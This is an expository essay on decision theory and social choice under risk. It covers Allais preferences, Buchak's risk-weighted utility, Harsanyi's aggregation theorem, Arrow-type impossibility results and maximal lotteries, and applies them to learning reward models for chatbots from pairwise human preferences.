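The simplest argument for independence is sure-thing reasoning. In the table, both options in a pair pay the same on tickets 1–89, $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second, so the choice makes no difference if one of those tickets comes up. On the later tickets, Certain pays exactly what Eleven Tickets pays, and Nearly Certain pays exactly what Ten Tickets pays. A person who ignores tickets 1–89 therefore faces the same choice in both pairs.

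Defenders of the Allais choices reply that the first 89 tickets do matter, because they determine whether ticket 100 removes a guarantee, as it does in the first pair but not in the second. According to Buchak, someone who cares about guarantees can have consistent values and reason consistently from them. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) mentions another worry, that people who depart from expected utility have preferences that don't match their own estimates of each act's worth. This worry assumes that expected utility is the right estimate, which Buchak denies.

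A more practical argument is that such people can lose money over a sequence of choices. Suppose someone who squares probabilities, with the utilities above, owns Nearly Certain. This person prefers Certain and pays a small fee to swap. A dealer then draws the ticket and reveals only whether it is above 89. If it is 89 or below, both lotteries pay $1 million, so the person paid the fee for nothing. If it is above 89, Certain still pays $1 million, but Nearly Certain now gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million. That chance has an REU of (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the sure million, so the person pays a second fee to swap back. Whichever ticket the dealer drew, the person ends up poorer than if they had kept Nearly Certain.

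The numbers are only an example, since anyone with the Allais preferences can be caught in some trap of this kind. Once people learn that their ticket is above 89, both original choices become the same choice, between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of five million. Whichever option they pick conflicts with one of their earlier preferences.

There are two obvious ways to avoid losing money. A person who foresees the second swap can refuse the first, but then has to settle for the lottery they like less. Or they can buy Certain and stick to it, reasoning that they chose it as part of a whole that included the other 89 tickets. But sticking to it means turning down what looks, at that moment, like the better option. A person who can't trust themselves to do that would pay the dealer not to reveal anything before the choice is final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this refusal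 of free information among the standard objections to theories like Buchak's.

Buchak holds that none of these arguments shows that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. The trap shows that someone with Allais preferences needs to plan ahead, but it doesn't show which of the two preferences is mistaken, or whether either is. How to represent such preferences depends largely on what the representation is for. As Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a mismatch between expected utility and people's actual choices may not matter to the theory as a norm. A developer could therefore assume independence as a correction to human error, but this would be the developer's own decision to overrule some people's considered choices, not something inferred from the data.

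### Putting the regret into the outcome

Another response keeps the formula but describes the outcomes differently. Someone who draws ticket 100 in Nearly Certain gets nothing after turning down a sure million, which is worse than just getting nothing. If this outcome has a utility of −k, and the others keep the values 0, 1 and 2, Nearly Certain has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.20 − 0.01k. Certain beats it if k is above 9. Ten Tickets still beats Eleven Tickets by 0.20 to 0.11, so expected utility now gives the usual pattern, but only if the regret is more than nine times as bad as the first million is good.

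Koch and colleagues work this idea out in full. Their utilities depend on what a person gets and also on what the person would have got from the alternative. In one formula, which they take from the economist David Bell, a person who receives y when the other option would have paid z has the utility

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z)).

With λ = 0.003 and statistically independent lotteries, this reproduces the choices over $3,000 and $4,000. It implies that winning nothing when the alternative would have paid $3,000 hurts as much as losing about $8,100. Koch and colleagues show that preferences of this form satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence, if the lotteries are over pairs of actual and forgone results, but can violate independence when treated as preferences over actual results alone.

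Philosophers have two main worries about redescription. First, it can make the theory empty, because any pattern of choices fits expected utility if we can split outcomes freely. John Broome proposed splitting two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. Wolfgang Schwarz objects that a person might irrationally prefer one anyway, and a description of that person's choices would have to include the difference. Second, redescription makes the axioms cover impossible lotteries. If Certain appeals partly because it is comforting to know in advance that the million is coming, a complete ranking must include a coin toss that gives "a million, known in advance" on heads.

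Buchak also denies that REU is just expected utility with richer outcomes. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she argues against Richard Pettigrew's claim that expected utility can capture every preference REU can. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson take another route, letting people value what might have been, or the chances themselves, an approach that also covers an example about fairness from the economist Peter Diamond.

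Redescription creates a more immediate problem for learning from comparisons. Suppose an interviewer knows exactly how a person values $0, $1 million and $5 million. The interviewer still doesn't know the utility of "nothing, after turning down a sure million", and can't learn it from comparisons among the plain sums. With ten plain results and two options, there are a hundred pairs of actual and forgone results to value. An annotator who reads a disastrous medical answer can't tell whether someone chose the chatbot that wrote it over a perfectly safe one, so the annotator's comparisons can't show how much worse that choice makes the answer.

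Even someone who knew all the utilities would often lack the data to use them. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. If they cure the same half, switching drugs would have helped nobody. If they cure opposite halves, switching would have cured every patient whose treatment failed, so there is much to regret. Both cases produce the same records, because each patient takes only one drug. Koch and colleagues report that these records suffice only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's result. With only two options, any such utility ranks policies in a given population the same way as some utility that ignores forgone results.

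### What this means for expected reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. The paper applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to complete histories of what an AI system observes and does. The expected value of a number assigned to each history can represent the goal exactly when the preferences satisfy the four axioms. So no expected reward can represent Allais preferences or CVaR over the plain outcomes.

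Their main example of a goal that fails is a constraint, which is a common thing for a company to want. A developer might want the most helpful chatbot with a rate of serious errors of at most 1%. If chatbot X scores 0.6 for helpfulness with an error rate of 0.5%, and chatbot Y scores 0.9 with an error rate of 1.5%, the developer chooses X. But if half of all prompts go to a third system that refuses everything, with no errors and no helpfulness, both mixtures meet the limit, with error rates of 0.25% and 0.75%. The developer then prefers the mixture with Y because it is more helpful, by 0.45 to 0.30. No single reward per response can produce both preferences. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same point about an animal that gathers food while keeping its total risk within a limit.

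A separate limit applies to rewards that a system collects step by step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that such rewards can't express even the standard risk-averse utility functions, although these satisfy independence, because the value of the next gain depends on the total so far. Assigning one number to each complete history avoids this problem but still can't express the Allais choices.

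Perfect answers to standard gambles wouldn't help either. Suppose Maya's switching point of 0.9 came from squaring probabilities. The middling outcome's true utility is then 0.9², or 0.81, but an interviewer who assumes expected utility records 0.9. If Maya must then choose between an even chance of the good or the middling outcome and a 94% chance of the good outcome with a 6% chance of disaster, the interviewer predicts the first, because its expected utility comes out at 0.95, against 0.94 for the second. Maya chooses the second, because its REU is 0.94² = 0.8836, against 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.19 = 0.8575 for the first.

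Tung and colleagues found errors of this kind in a simulation of robots moving among pedestrians. Artificial users compared actions by their distributions of results, and a learner tried to infer the users' values. When the users followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed expected utility chose worse actions than one that also estimated how users weight risk, and more data did not fix this. When the users followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better. The study shows what happens if people choose according to prospect theory, but it had no human participants, so it doesn't measure how many do.

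If preferences are holistic, a policy also can't be valued by scoring each response by the value of its consequences and averaging the scores, as it can under expected utility. For example, a person might square probabilities and assign a utility of 1 if a user ends up well and 0 otherwise. A response that works half the time then scores 0.25, and one that always works scores 1. A policy that gives each response half the time leaves 75% of users well, which this person values at 0.5625. Averaging the two scores gives 0.625, and applying the squared weights to them gives 0.4375. Neither matches 0.5625, because the person cares about the final distribution, which can't be recovered from the scores. Critics have used this feature to object to Buchak's treatment of the Allais choices, since a "certain" million is itself a lottery over how the rest of one's life goes.

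For small changes to a given policy, though, one number per outcome is nearly enough. With squared probabilities, a small change in the chance of avoiding disaster is weighted in proportion to that chance's current size, and so is a small change in the chance of a good answer. Around assistant B, where both chances are 99%, the two steps of the ladder keep their usual relative weights. Around assistant A, which never gives a good answer, the upper step gets almost no weight, so the person would accept hardly any risk of disaster for a slightly better chance of a good answer. The reward for a good answer therefore depends on the current policy, and a developer would have to recompute it as training changes the policy.

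## Can individual preferences over lotteries be combined into a group preference?

Suppose every member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, and the group is to do the same. Then the group's ranking respects unanimous agreement only if it follows a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The economist John Harsanyi published this result, the social aggregation theorem, in 1955. Some papers on training AI systems cite it as a reason to average people's rewards, although the theorem requires information that those papers don't collect.

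### Harsanyi's theorem

Mongin and Pivato state the theorem with three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- The group follows the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If at least one person prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

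Write Uᵢ for person i's expected utility and W for the group's. There are then positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

To prove it, we describe each lottery by a list of the expected utilities it gives to the n people. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. W therefore depends only on the list. Each person's expected utility for a coin toss between two lotteries is the average of their expected utilities for the two. The same is true of the group, because its preferences also satisfy the axioms. Other mixtures work the same way, with weighted averages, so averaging two lists also averages their values of W. Such a function must be a weighted sum of the entries in the list, plus a constant. The second half of the Pareto principle lets us choose weights that are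 all positive.

Suppose Maya and Tom, who value the middling outcome at 0.9 and 0.5, must share either that outcome or the 80/20 lottery. If the group's utilities run from 0 to 1, as theirs do, the two weights add up to 1. With a weight of a on Maya, the group's utility for the middling outcome is

0.9a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 + 0.4a.

With equal weights, the middling outcome is worth 0.7 to the group and the lottery is worth 0.8, so the group takes the lottery. If Maya's weight is above 0.75, the group takes the middling outcome instead.

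We can reach the same answer without the theorem in a case this small. Both people prefer a gamble between good and disaster to the middling outcome if the chance of good is above 90%, and both reject the gamble if the chance is below 50%. The group must therefore switch to preferring the gamble at some chance between 50% and 90%, and each chance in that range corresponds to one pair of weights.

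The theorem requires each person's preferences over lotteries. Maya and Tom agree about every pair of sure outcomes, so someone who collected only those comparisons would find no disagreement. The comparisons would also be consistent with a group switching point of 20%. With that switching point, the group would accept a gamble with a 30% chance of the good outcome, even though Maya and Tom would both reject it.

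### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get. Multiplying all of Maya's utilities by ten and dividing Maya's weight by ten leaves the group's preferences unchanged, so a weight has no meaning until the scale of each person's utilities is fixed.

One convention, relative utilitarianism, scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and adds them up, as in the equal-weights calculation above. This treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for everybody, even if disaster means death for Maya and an upset stomach for Tom. Weighting the gaps by how much they matter to each person requires a comparison between people that none of the three premises provides. Harsanyi at first accepted that different observers might use different weights, and Mongin and Pivato regret that he later gave up this view.

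Harsanyi also argued separately for equal weights. He imagined an observer who has the same chance of becoming anyone in society and would take on that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. If the observer satisfies the axioms and judges each life by the preferences of the person living it, the observer ranks lotteries by the average of everyone's utilities. This average still depends on how we scale those utilities. The observer must also set aside all their own preferences, and critics have questioned who would then be making the judgement.

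### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi interpreted the weighted sum as society's total welfare and thought he had given utilitarianism a new foundation. Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in the sum only represent choices between lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is.

Suppose again that Maya and Tom both place the middling outcome exactly halfway between disaster and good when no risk is involved, so that Maya's 0.9 comes from a dislike of risk. Consider a lottery with a 60% chance of the good outcome and a 40% chance of disaster. Their total expected welfare is 1.2 for the lottery and 1 for the middling outcome, but their total expected utility is 1.2 for the lottery and 1.4 for the middling outcome. A utilitarian who cares about welfare would therefore choose the lottery, while Harsanyi's formula with equal weights ranks the middling outcome higher.

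Mongin and Pivato reply to Sen, as they do to the similar argument about strength of preference, that these utilities may still measure welfare even if the axioms don't show it. Either way, the group's ranking still comes from adding one term per person, even if we describe each person's preferences by some other number. The group's trade-offs among some members therefore don't depend on how the others fare.

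Another reply is that welfare has no scale except the one that choices under risk provide. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, argues against this with an example. Suppose you care only about one person's welfare and know that this person is in pain. You are about to learn either that the person is risk-averse and in less pain, or that the person is risk-seeking and in more pain. If attitudes to risk helped to determine welfare, some such pairs would be equally good news, but it seems clear that you should hope for less pain. Cibinel doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but it seems to me a good reason not to treat the link between utility and welfare as a matter of definition.

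### How alignment papers use the theorem

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover a population's average utility from pairwise comparisons and cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify that target. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of individual utilities. Both papers use the Bradley–Terry model to describe how each person chooses between two single responses or actions. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities are over deterministic outcomes, while the theorem's are over lotteries.

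This difference can undo the justification. Suppose everyone in a population has Maya's preferences over lotteries, and picks a good answer over a middling one 95% of the time and a middling answer over a disastrous one 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model puts both gaps at about 3, so the average rewards are 0 for disastrous answers, 3 for middling ones and 6 for good ones. A policy that gives 80% good answers and 20% disastrous ones has an expected reward of 4.8, against 3 for a policy that always gives middling answers. The first policy has the higher average reward, but everyone prefers the second. The average therefore violates the Pareto principle, which is one of the theorem's premises.

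Suppose instead that each person's rewards did match their utilities over lotteries, apart from scale. The average reward would then be one of Harsanyi's weighted sums, but the weights would depend on how consistently people answer. If two annotators have the same preferences over lotteries, but one answers less consistently and so has reward gaps half as large, that annotator gets half the weight. Harsanyi's theorem allows these weights but gives no reason to choose them.

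In general, Aouad and colleagues aim to recover only the ranking of responses by average utility, which is not enough to compare many pairs of policies. If utilities are linear in a response's features, their method can recover the averages up to a common scale, under further assumptions about how people differ. Those averages would be enough to rank policies by average utility, but they would still be estimated from choices between certain outcomes. To use Harsanyi's theorem, a developer needs either comparisons of lotteries or a separate reason to believe consistent choices reveal what risks people would accept.

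### Arrow's problem returns

Harsanyi's theorem is about one fixed set of individual preferences, called a profile, but a voting rule or a training method has to work for whatever profile it is given. In 1967 the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's impossibility would still hold for such rules even if individuals and society all had von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

In *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, Schmeidler and Kalai (1977) proved the conjecture with an added continuity axiom and held that it was false without one. But according to Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that the axiom was unnecessary.

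The result applies when there are at least four alternatives and both the individuals and the group rank lotteries by expected utility. The aggregation rule must accept every combination of individual preferences and respect unanimity. It must also satisfy a version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the group's ranking of lotteries over some of the alternatives depends only on how individuals rank lotteries over those same alternatives. Any rule that meets these conditions copies one person's preferences.

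Relative utilitarianism avoids dictatorship by violating the independence condition. Suppose Maya and Tom are choosing a holiday. Maya's utilities are 1 for the beach, 0.4 for the mountains and 0 for a city. Tom's are 1 for the mountains, 0.5 for the beach and 0 for a city. The beach has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.4. Tom then comes to like cities more than beaches. The beach is now his worst option, so its utility for him falls to 0 and the mountains win by 1.4 to 1. The group's preference between the beach and the mountains has reversed, although neither Maya nor Tom has changed which of the two they prefer. The reversal would still occur if there were a fourth holiday that both people rated between their best and worst.

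The two theorems are consistent because Harsanyi's theorem allows the weights to change with the profile. The group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum both before and after Tom's change of mind, as the theorem requires. But the change doubles the gap between the mountains and the beach on Tom's scale, from 0.5 to 1, which doubles the influence of Tom's preference between them. Harsanyi's premises allow this because they apply to one profile at a time. The reversal violates Arrow's condition, which restricts how the group's ranking can change between profiles.

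Measuring everyone's utility in a common unit would solve the problem. Tom's opinion of cities would then not affect how much the choice between mountains and beach matters to him, and adding utilities would respect both unanimity and independence. But neither a ranking nor a standard gamble provides such a unit. Brandl and Brandt solve the problem differently, by dropping expected utility and transitivity, as the next section explains.

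### Fairness and the coin toss

Other objections concern the premises that Harsanyi applies to a single profile. Economists usually divide the ways of combining preferences over lotteries into *ex ante* and *ex post*, meaning before and after chance settles the outcome. Under the ex ante criterion, each person evaluates whole lotteries and the group respects any unanimous preference between them. Under the ex post criterion, the group looks at how everyone fares in each possible outcome, respects unanimity about outcomes, and decides for itself how to weigh the risks. In Harsanyi's theorem, the group meets both criteria.

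In 1967 Peter Diamond published an example that challenges the second premise. In Mark Machina's version, a mother has one present that she can't divide, and two children who want it equally. She can give it to the first child or toss a coin. If the present is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the children's expected utilities add up to 1 either way. The mother doesn't mind which child gets it, so the independence axiom implies she shouldn't mind whether she tosses a coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second child a fair chance.

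Harsanyi first replied that society should meet ordinary standards of rationality. But Sen pointed out that the example is meant to test whether the independence axiom is such a standard. Harsanyi also argued that a fair lottery has already taken place, because each person could have been born as either child. Simon Grant and colleagues answer that a chance of having been someone else need not count the same as a chance of getting the present.

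An ex ante egalitarian compares the children's prospects and judges the coin toss better, because it gives each child an expected utility of 0.5, while the direct gift gives 1 to one child and 0 to the other. An ex post egalitarian compares the results and judges the two options equally good, because one child goes without in both cases.

The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal developed rules that favour the toss. One rule of this kind is

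W = U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂,

which gives 1.25 for the toss and 1 for the direct gift. With utilities that are never negative, it respects unanimity, but it gives up the independence axiom for the group. It also has an awkward consequence. If the coin favours the first child, the mother is back where she started, and the formula recommends tossing again. To stop, she has to count the toss she has already made as part of what is fair. Expected reward can't favour the toss at all, because a mixture of two responses with equal rewards has the same average reward as either one alone.

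Favoring ex post equality can go against what everyone wants. Mongin and Pivato consider two options in which a coin decides who does better. In the first, one person gets a utility of 81 and the other gets 9. In the second, they get 64 and 25. Each person expects 45 from the first option and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But the second is more equal whichever way the coin lands. If we favor equality by adding the square roots of the utilities, the second option scores 13 and the first scores 12.

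The choice between the criteria affects how much a society spends on preventing rare disasters. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, who favour the ex post criterion, observe that ex post equality usually favours spending more on dangers such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, which pose a small risk to everyone but harm a few people very badly.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

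In Harsanyi's theorem, everyone faces the same lotteries with the same probabilities. People who disagree about the probabilities can agree on a choice for contradictory reasons, which Mongin called spurious unanimity.

In a variant of Mongin and Pivato's example, Maya and Tom share a chatbot and can replace it with a new one. If most of their questions next year are medical, the new chatbot makes Maya better off by 20 and Tom worse off by 25. If most are legal, it makes Tom better off by 20 and Maya worse off by 25. Maya thinks there is a 60% chance that most will be medical, and Tom thinks there is a 60% chance that most will be legal. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, so both want the new chatbot. But if we count their utilities equally, the total falls by 5 in either case. They could not both expect a gain if they agreed on the probabilities, since Maya expects one only if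 the chance of mostly medical questions is above about 56%, and Tom only if it is below about 44%.

Mongin proved in 1995 that this is a general problem. Suppose two people and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty, the group respects unanimity, and the two people agree about at least one choice. If their utilities differ, their probabilities must be identical. This is because the weighted sum multiplies each person's utility in a situation by the probability that person assigns to that situation. If Maya and Tom are otherwise weighted equally, Maya's utilities count 3 to 2 against Tom's when the questions are mostly medical, and 2 to 3 when they are mostly legal. The group would therefore value the same outcome differently in the two situations, which Savage's axioms don't allow.

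On the ex ante view, Maya and Tom should get the chatbot they both want. On the ex post view, the group should settle on its own probabilities and respect unanimous preferences only when they are about outcomes. The main argument for the ex post view is that people have authority over what they value but not over the facts, and evidence can show that Maya's or Tom's forecast is wrong.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 2004 in which the group respects unanimity only if people also agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. The group's utilities for outcomes are then a weighted sum of individuals' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individuals' probabilities. This blocks the purchase of the new chatbot, but the compromise can fail when people have different evidence.

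Suppose a server fault has one of three causes, with initial probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Maya learns that it isn't the third cause and becomes 96% sure it's the first, while Tom learns that it isn't the first and becomes 96% sure it's the third. Each therefore gives a repair that works for both the first and third causes a 96% chance of success, and prefers it to one that works only for the second. Under the compromise, the group should prefer it too. But Maya's and Tom's evidence together rules out the first and third causes, so the fault must have the second.

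Mongin and Pivato (2019) call this problem complementary ignorance in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*. They propose a compromise that starts from the ex post criterion. The group respects unanimity about risks to which everyone assigns the same probabilities, such as a coin toss. For everything else, it forms its own probabilities, which need not be an average of the members'. This avoids both spurious unanimity and complementary ignorance, but does not specify how the group should form those probabilities.

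The philosophers Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse have raised a further difficulty for the ex post view. An outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. For example, two annotators might both prefer a blunt answer about a symptom, one expecting it to send the reader to a doctor and the other expecting it to save the reader a trip. The data would contain two votes for the same answer but no record of the disagreement about its effect.

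### Different attitudes to risk

If people violate the independence axiom, Harsanyi's second and third premises can conflict. Suppose everyone in a group makes the usual Allais choices, and they all receive the same prize. The Pareto principle then requires the group to make those choices too, which violates independence. The ex ante approach allows this violation, while the ex post approach gives the group its own attitude to risk and overrules its members.

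Expected utility doesn't remove the conflict if we measure welfare separately from risk. Cibinel imagines two patients whose welfare is 0 if they stay ill, 5 if they partly recover and 10 if they are fully cured. One medicine fully cures one patient and leaves the other ill, and each patient is equally likely to be the one cured. Another medicine is certain to give both a partial recovery. The patients have the same evidence, and each cares only about their own welfare.

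Two patients who like taking risks both prefer the first medicine, while two who dislike risk both prefer the second. Assume that one policy can be better than another only if it gives a better outcome in at least one case, and that it doesn't matter which of the two patients is cured. If we respect the patients' preferences, "one cured, one ill" is then better than "both partly recovered" for the pair who like risk and worse for the pair who dislike it, even though the welfare levels are the same for both pairs.

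Cibinel concludes that a group that respects people's shared choices about risk can't also accept welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters in comparing outcomes. A welfarist who takes the ex post view can give the two outcomes a fixed ranking, but must then overrule one of the pairs.

The problem is worse if people's attitudes to risk differ. Suppose the first patient dislikes risk and the second likes it. One of them must take a gamble that leads to a welfare level of 10 or 0, depending on a coin toss, while the other gets 5 for certain. Both want the second patient to take the gamble. But however the coin lands, the welfare levels are the same whichever patient gambles, except that the patients are swapped. If it doesn't matter who gets which level, the two options are equally good in every case, and the group has no reason to follow the patients' unanimous preference.

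Cibinel describes two ways to keep respecting unanimity, each with a drawback. One is to add up utilities that reflect each person's attitude to risk. In Cibinel's example, 10 units of welfare count as 10 for a risk-neutral person and 8 for a risk-averse person, while 2 units count as 2 for the first and 3 for the second. The group then gives the large benefit to the risk-neutral person and the small one to the risk-averse person, rather than the reverse, even when neither option involves risk.

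The other approach is to judge outcomes by the policies that produced them, ranking one outcome at least as high as another if everyone finds its policy at least as good. If everyone prefers a risky policy and it turns out badly for all of them, this rule still ranks that result above any result of the policy they rejected, even one in which everyone does very well.

Cibinel proves that if more than one attitude to risk is reasonable, any rule that respects unanimity and never contradicts its own ranking of outcomes has one of two problems. Either people's attitudes to risk affect who gets priority when there is no risk, or the rule ranks one outcome above another although everyone is equally well off in both. Someone who rejects both can insist that only one attitude to risk is reasonable, or accept that a group may sometimes choose a policy that every informed and rational person affected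 by it would reject.

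## What group preference over lotteries follows from majority comparisons alone?

When Tom changed his mind about cities, the group switched from the beach to the mountains, although nobody had changed their mind about those two. Under expected utility, a group that respects unanimity can rule out such reversals only by copying one person's preferences. Brandl and Brandt show that a fairer rule exists if we give up expected utility and allow cycles in preferences over lotteries. The rule needs only majority votes between pairs of sure outcomes, but it works only if nobody's preferences reflect how much better one outcome is than another.

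In a 1951 book on his theorem, Arrow remarked that someone who can choose between two alternatives can also choose any probability distribution over them, and that a broader idea of rationality might then resolve his paradox.

### Preferences without transitivity

Brandl and Brandt allow individuals and groups to have any preferences over lotteries that meet three conditions:

- Continuity: if a person prefers p to q, a small enough change to either lottery leaves that preference in place.
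- Convexity: if two lotteries are both better than p, so is any mixture of them. The same goes for two lotteries that are both worse than p, both at least as good or both at most as good.
- Symmetry: among the mixtures of any three lotteries, the person's lines of indifference are either parallel or all meet at one point.

Neither transitivity nor the independence axiom is on the list. Preferences meet the three conditions exactly when some function φ gives a number to every pair of outcomes, and the person prefers p to q whenever

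φ(p,q) = Σ p(a) · q(b) · φ(a,b)

is positive. The sum runs over every outcome a that p might give and every outcome b that q might give. The number φ(a,b) is the advantage of a over b, and φ(b,a) is the same number with the opposite sign. The mathematician Peter Fishburn introduced this representation in 1982 under the name skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. Expected utility is the special case in which the advantage is a difference between two utilities, φ(a,b) = u(a) − u(b). In general the advantages need not come from a single scale, so a can beat b, b can beat c, and c can beat a.

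A person whose preferences among three options form a cycle has no best option among the three, which is the usual argument for transitivity. But the person can have a best option if mixtures of the three are also available. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another move, yet a player who picks each a third of the time does not lose on average to any strategy. The economist Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that continuity and convexity guarantee an unbeaten option whenever all mixtures are available.

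Choosing unbeaten options is also consistent across menus. An option chosen from a large menu is chosen from any smaller menu that contains it, and an option chosen from each of two menus is still chosen when the menus are combined. Brandl and Brandt prove that any continuous method of choice with these two properties picks the options that are unbeaten under some continuous and convex preference.

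### What Arrow's conditions then require

The group's rule must respect unanimity and satisfy the previous section's version of Arrow's independence condition. Brandl and Brandt also require anonymity, meaning that swapping two people's preferences never changes the result. The rule must also handle a fairly wide range of preferences, including those of people who exactly disagree with each other and people who are indifferent to everything.

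Their first theorem is that, with at least four alternatives, such a rule exists only if everyone has pairwise comparison (PC) preferences. A person with PC preferences prefers p to q if p is more likely than q to give the better outcome when we draw one outcome independently from each. In terms of φ, the advantage of a over b is 1 if a is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 if they are equally good. A person's ranking of sure outcomes therefore determines all their preferences over lotteries.

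The second theorem, for at least five alternatives, is that the group must then add up everyone's φ, with equal weights if the rule is anonymous. Since each preference counts as 1, the total for a pair is the majority margin M(a,b), the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. The group prefers p to q when

Σ p(a) · q(b) · M(a,b) > 0.

We can also think of this as drawing an outcome from each lottery, showing the two outcomes to a randomly chosen person and asking which is better. The group prefers the lottery whose outcome the person is more likely to choose. When each lottery has only one possible outcome, this is ordinary majority voting.

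The holiday example helps explain why strength of preference must be ignored. In lotteries between only the mountains and the beach, someone who prefers the mountains wants the highest possible chance of the mountains, whether the preference is mild or intense. Preferences over these lotteries therefore contain no information about strength. The independence condition forbids the group from using any other information to compare them, such as Tom's opinion of cities. With PC preferences, his preference for the mountains counts as 1 whatever that opinion is. If Maya and Tom are the only voters, the group is indifferent between the beach and the mountains both before and after his change of mind.

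Expected utility and PC preferences overlap only for people who sort the alternatives into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. If someone ranks a above b and b above c, PC preferences set all three pairwise advantages to 1, but under expected utility the advantage of a over c must be the sum of the other two. Brandl and Brandt prove that if both the individuals and the group maximise expected utility, an anonymous rule can meet Arrow's conditions only if everyone uses two classes, which excludes users who distinguish between good, mediocre and disastrous answers. With at least four alternatives, the rule must be approval voting, in which the group's utility for an alternative is the number of people who accept it.

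These results are sensitive to their assumptions. With only three alternatives, the advantage of the best over the worst can be up to 1 + 1/n times as large as the other two advantages in a group of n people, or 1.01 times as large in a group of 100. Brandl and Brandt also construct a rule without anonymity, for three people weighted 2, 3 and 4, that tolerates small differences in strength and has no dictator. If the group's preference between any two lotteries had to depend only on people's preferences between those two, no anonymous rule would qualify.

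### What a PC preference leaves out

Pairwise comparison (PC) preferences never contradict the ranking of outcomes. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong point out in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* that anyone with PC preferences favours a lottery over any it dominates. The problems arise with pairs of lotteries in which neither dominates the other.

Suppose the choice is between the middling outcome for sure and a lottery with a 51% chance of the good outcome and a 49% chance of disaster. A person with PC preferences takes the lottery, however bad the disaster is, because it gives the better result 51% of the time. Maya would refuse it, because she wants at least a 90% chance of the good outcome. Tom would take it, but only because his utility for the middling outcome is exactly halfway between his utilities for the other two, which makes him switch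 at 50%.

Even Tom disagrees with PC preferences in other cases. With three outcomes, they rank lotteries by a single ratio:

(chance of avoiding disaster) / (chance of missing the good outcome).

Suppose one chatbot gives 90% good answers, 5% mediocre and 5% disastrous, while another gives 90.2% good, 3.8% mediocre and 6% disastrous. Dividing each chatbot's probability of a non-disastrous answer by its probability of an answer that isn't good gives 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 for the first and 0.94/0.098 = 9.6 for the second, so PC preferences favour the second. Tom prefers the first, which gives him an expected utility of 0.925 rather than 0.921. The second chatbot gives one more disastrous answer in every 100 and only one more good answer in every 500. It still wins under PC preferences because a mediocre answer already loses to the other chatbot's good answers about nine times in ten, so replacing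 it with a disastrous one changes the result of few comparisons.

With four or more outcomes, PC preferences can also cycle, a result known as the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox after the two mathematicians who described it in 1959. Here is Brandl and Brandt's example, retold with three chatbots and a fourth kind of answer, "excellent", that is better than good:

| Chatbot | Excellent | Good | Mediocre | Disastrous |
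|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Bold | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Mixed | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Steady beats Bold by 60% to 40%, because Bold usually fails. Bold beats Mixed by 40% to 36%, and in the remaining 24% of cases both give disastrous answers. Mixed beats Steady by 60% to 40%. The preferences form a cycle even though the ranking of the four kinds of answer is consistent.

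This is a sensible way to choose in some situations. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) describes a fund manager who rewards the broker whose portfolio earns the most in a year. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A is likely to beat B, B is likely to beat C, and C is likely to beat A (with probability 5/9), so a broker who wants the reward should choose according to what the rival holds. This broker cares only about winning, but someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine cares a great deal about how bad the result is.

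A common objection to circular preferences is that someone could charge a person who has them a small fee for each swap around the circle, forever. Brandl and Brandt reply that the person wouldn't keep swapping if all the mixtures were available. In the chatbot example, the unbeaten mixture uses Steady 1/11 of the time and Bold and Mixed 5/11 each. It ties with each of the three, so the person has no reason to pay for another swap. This answers the objection, but the mixture gives a disastrous answer 45% of the time, while Steady never does.

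### Computing a maximal lottery

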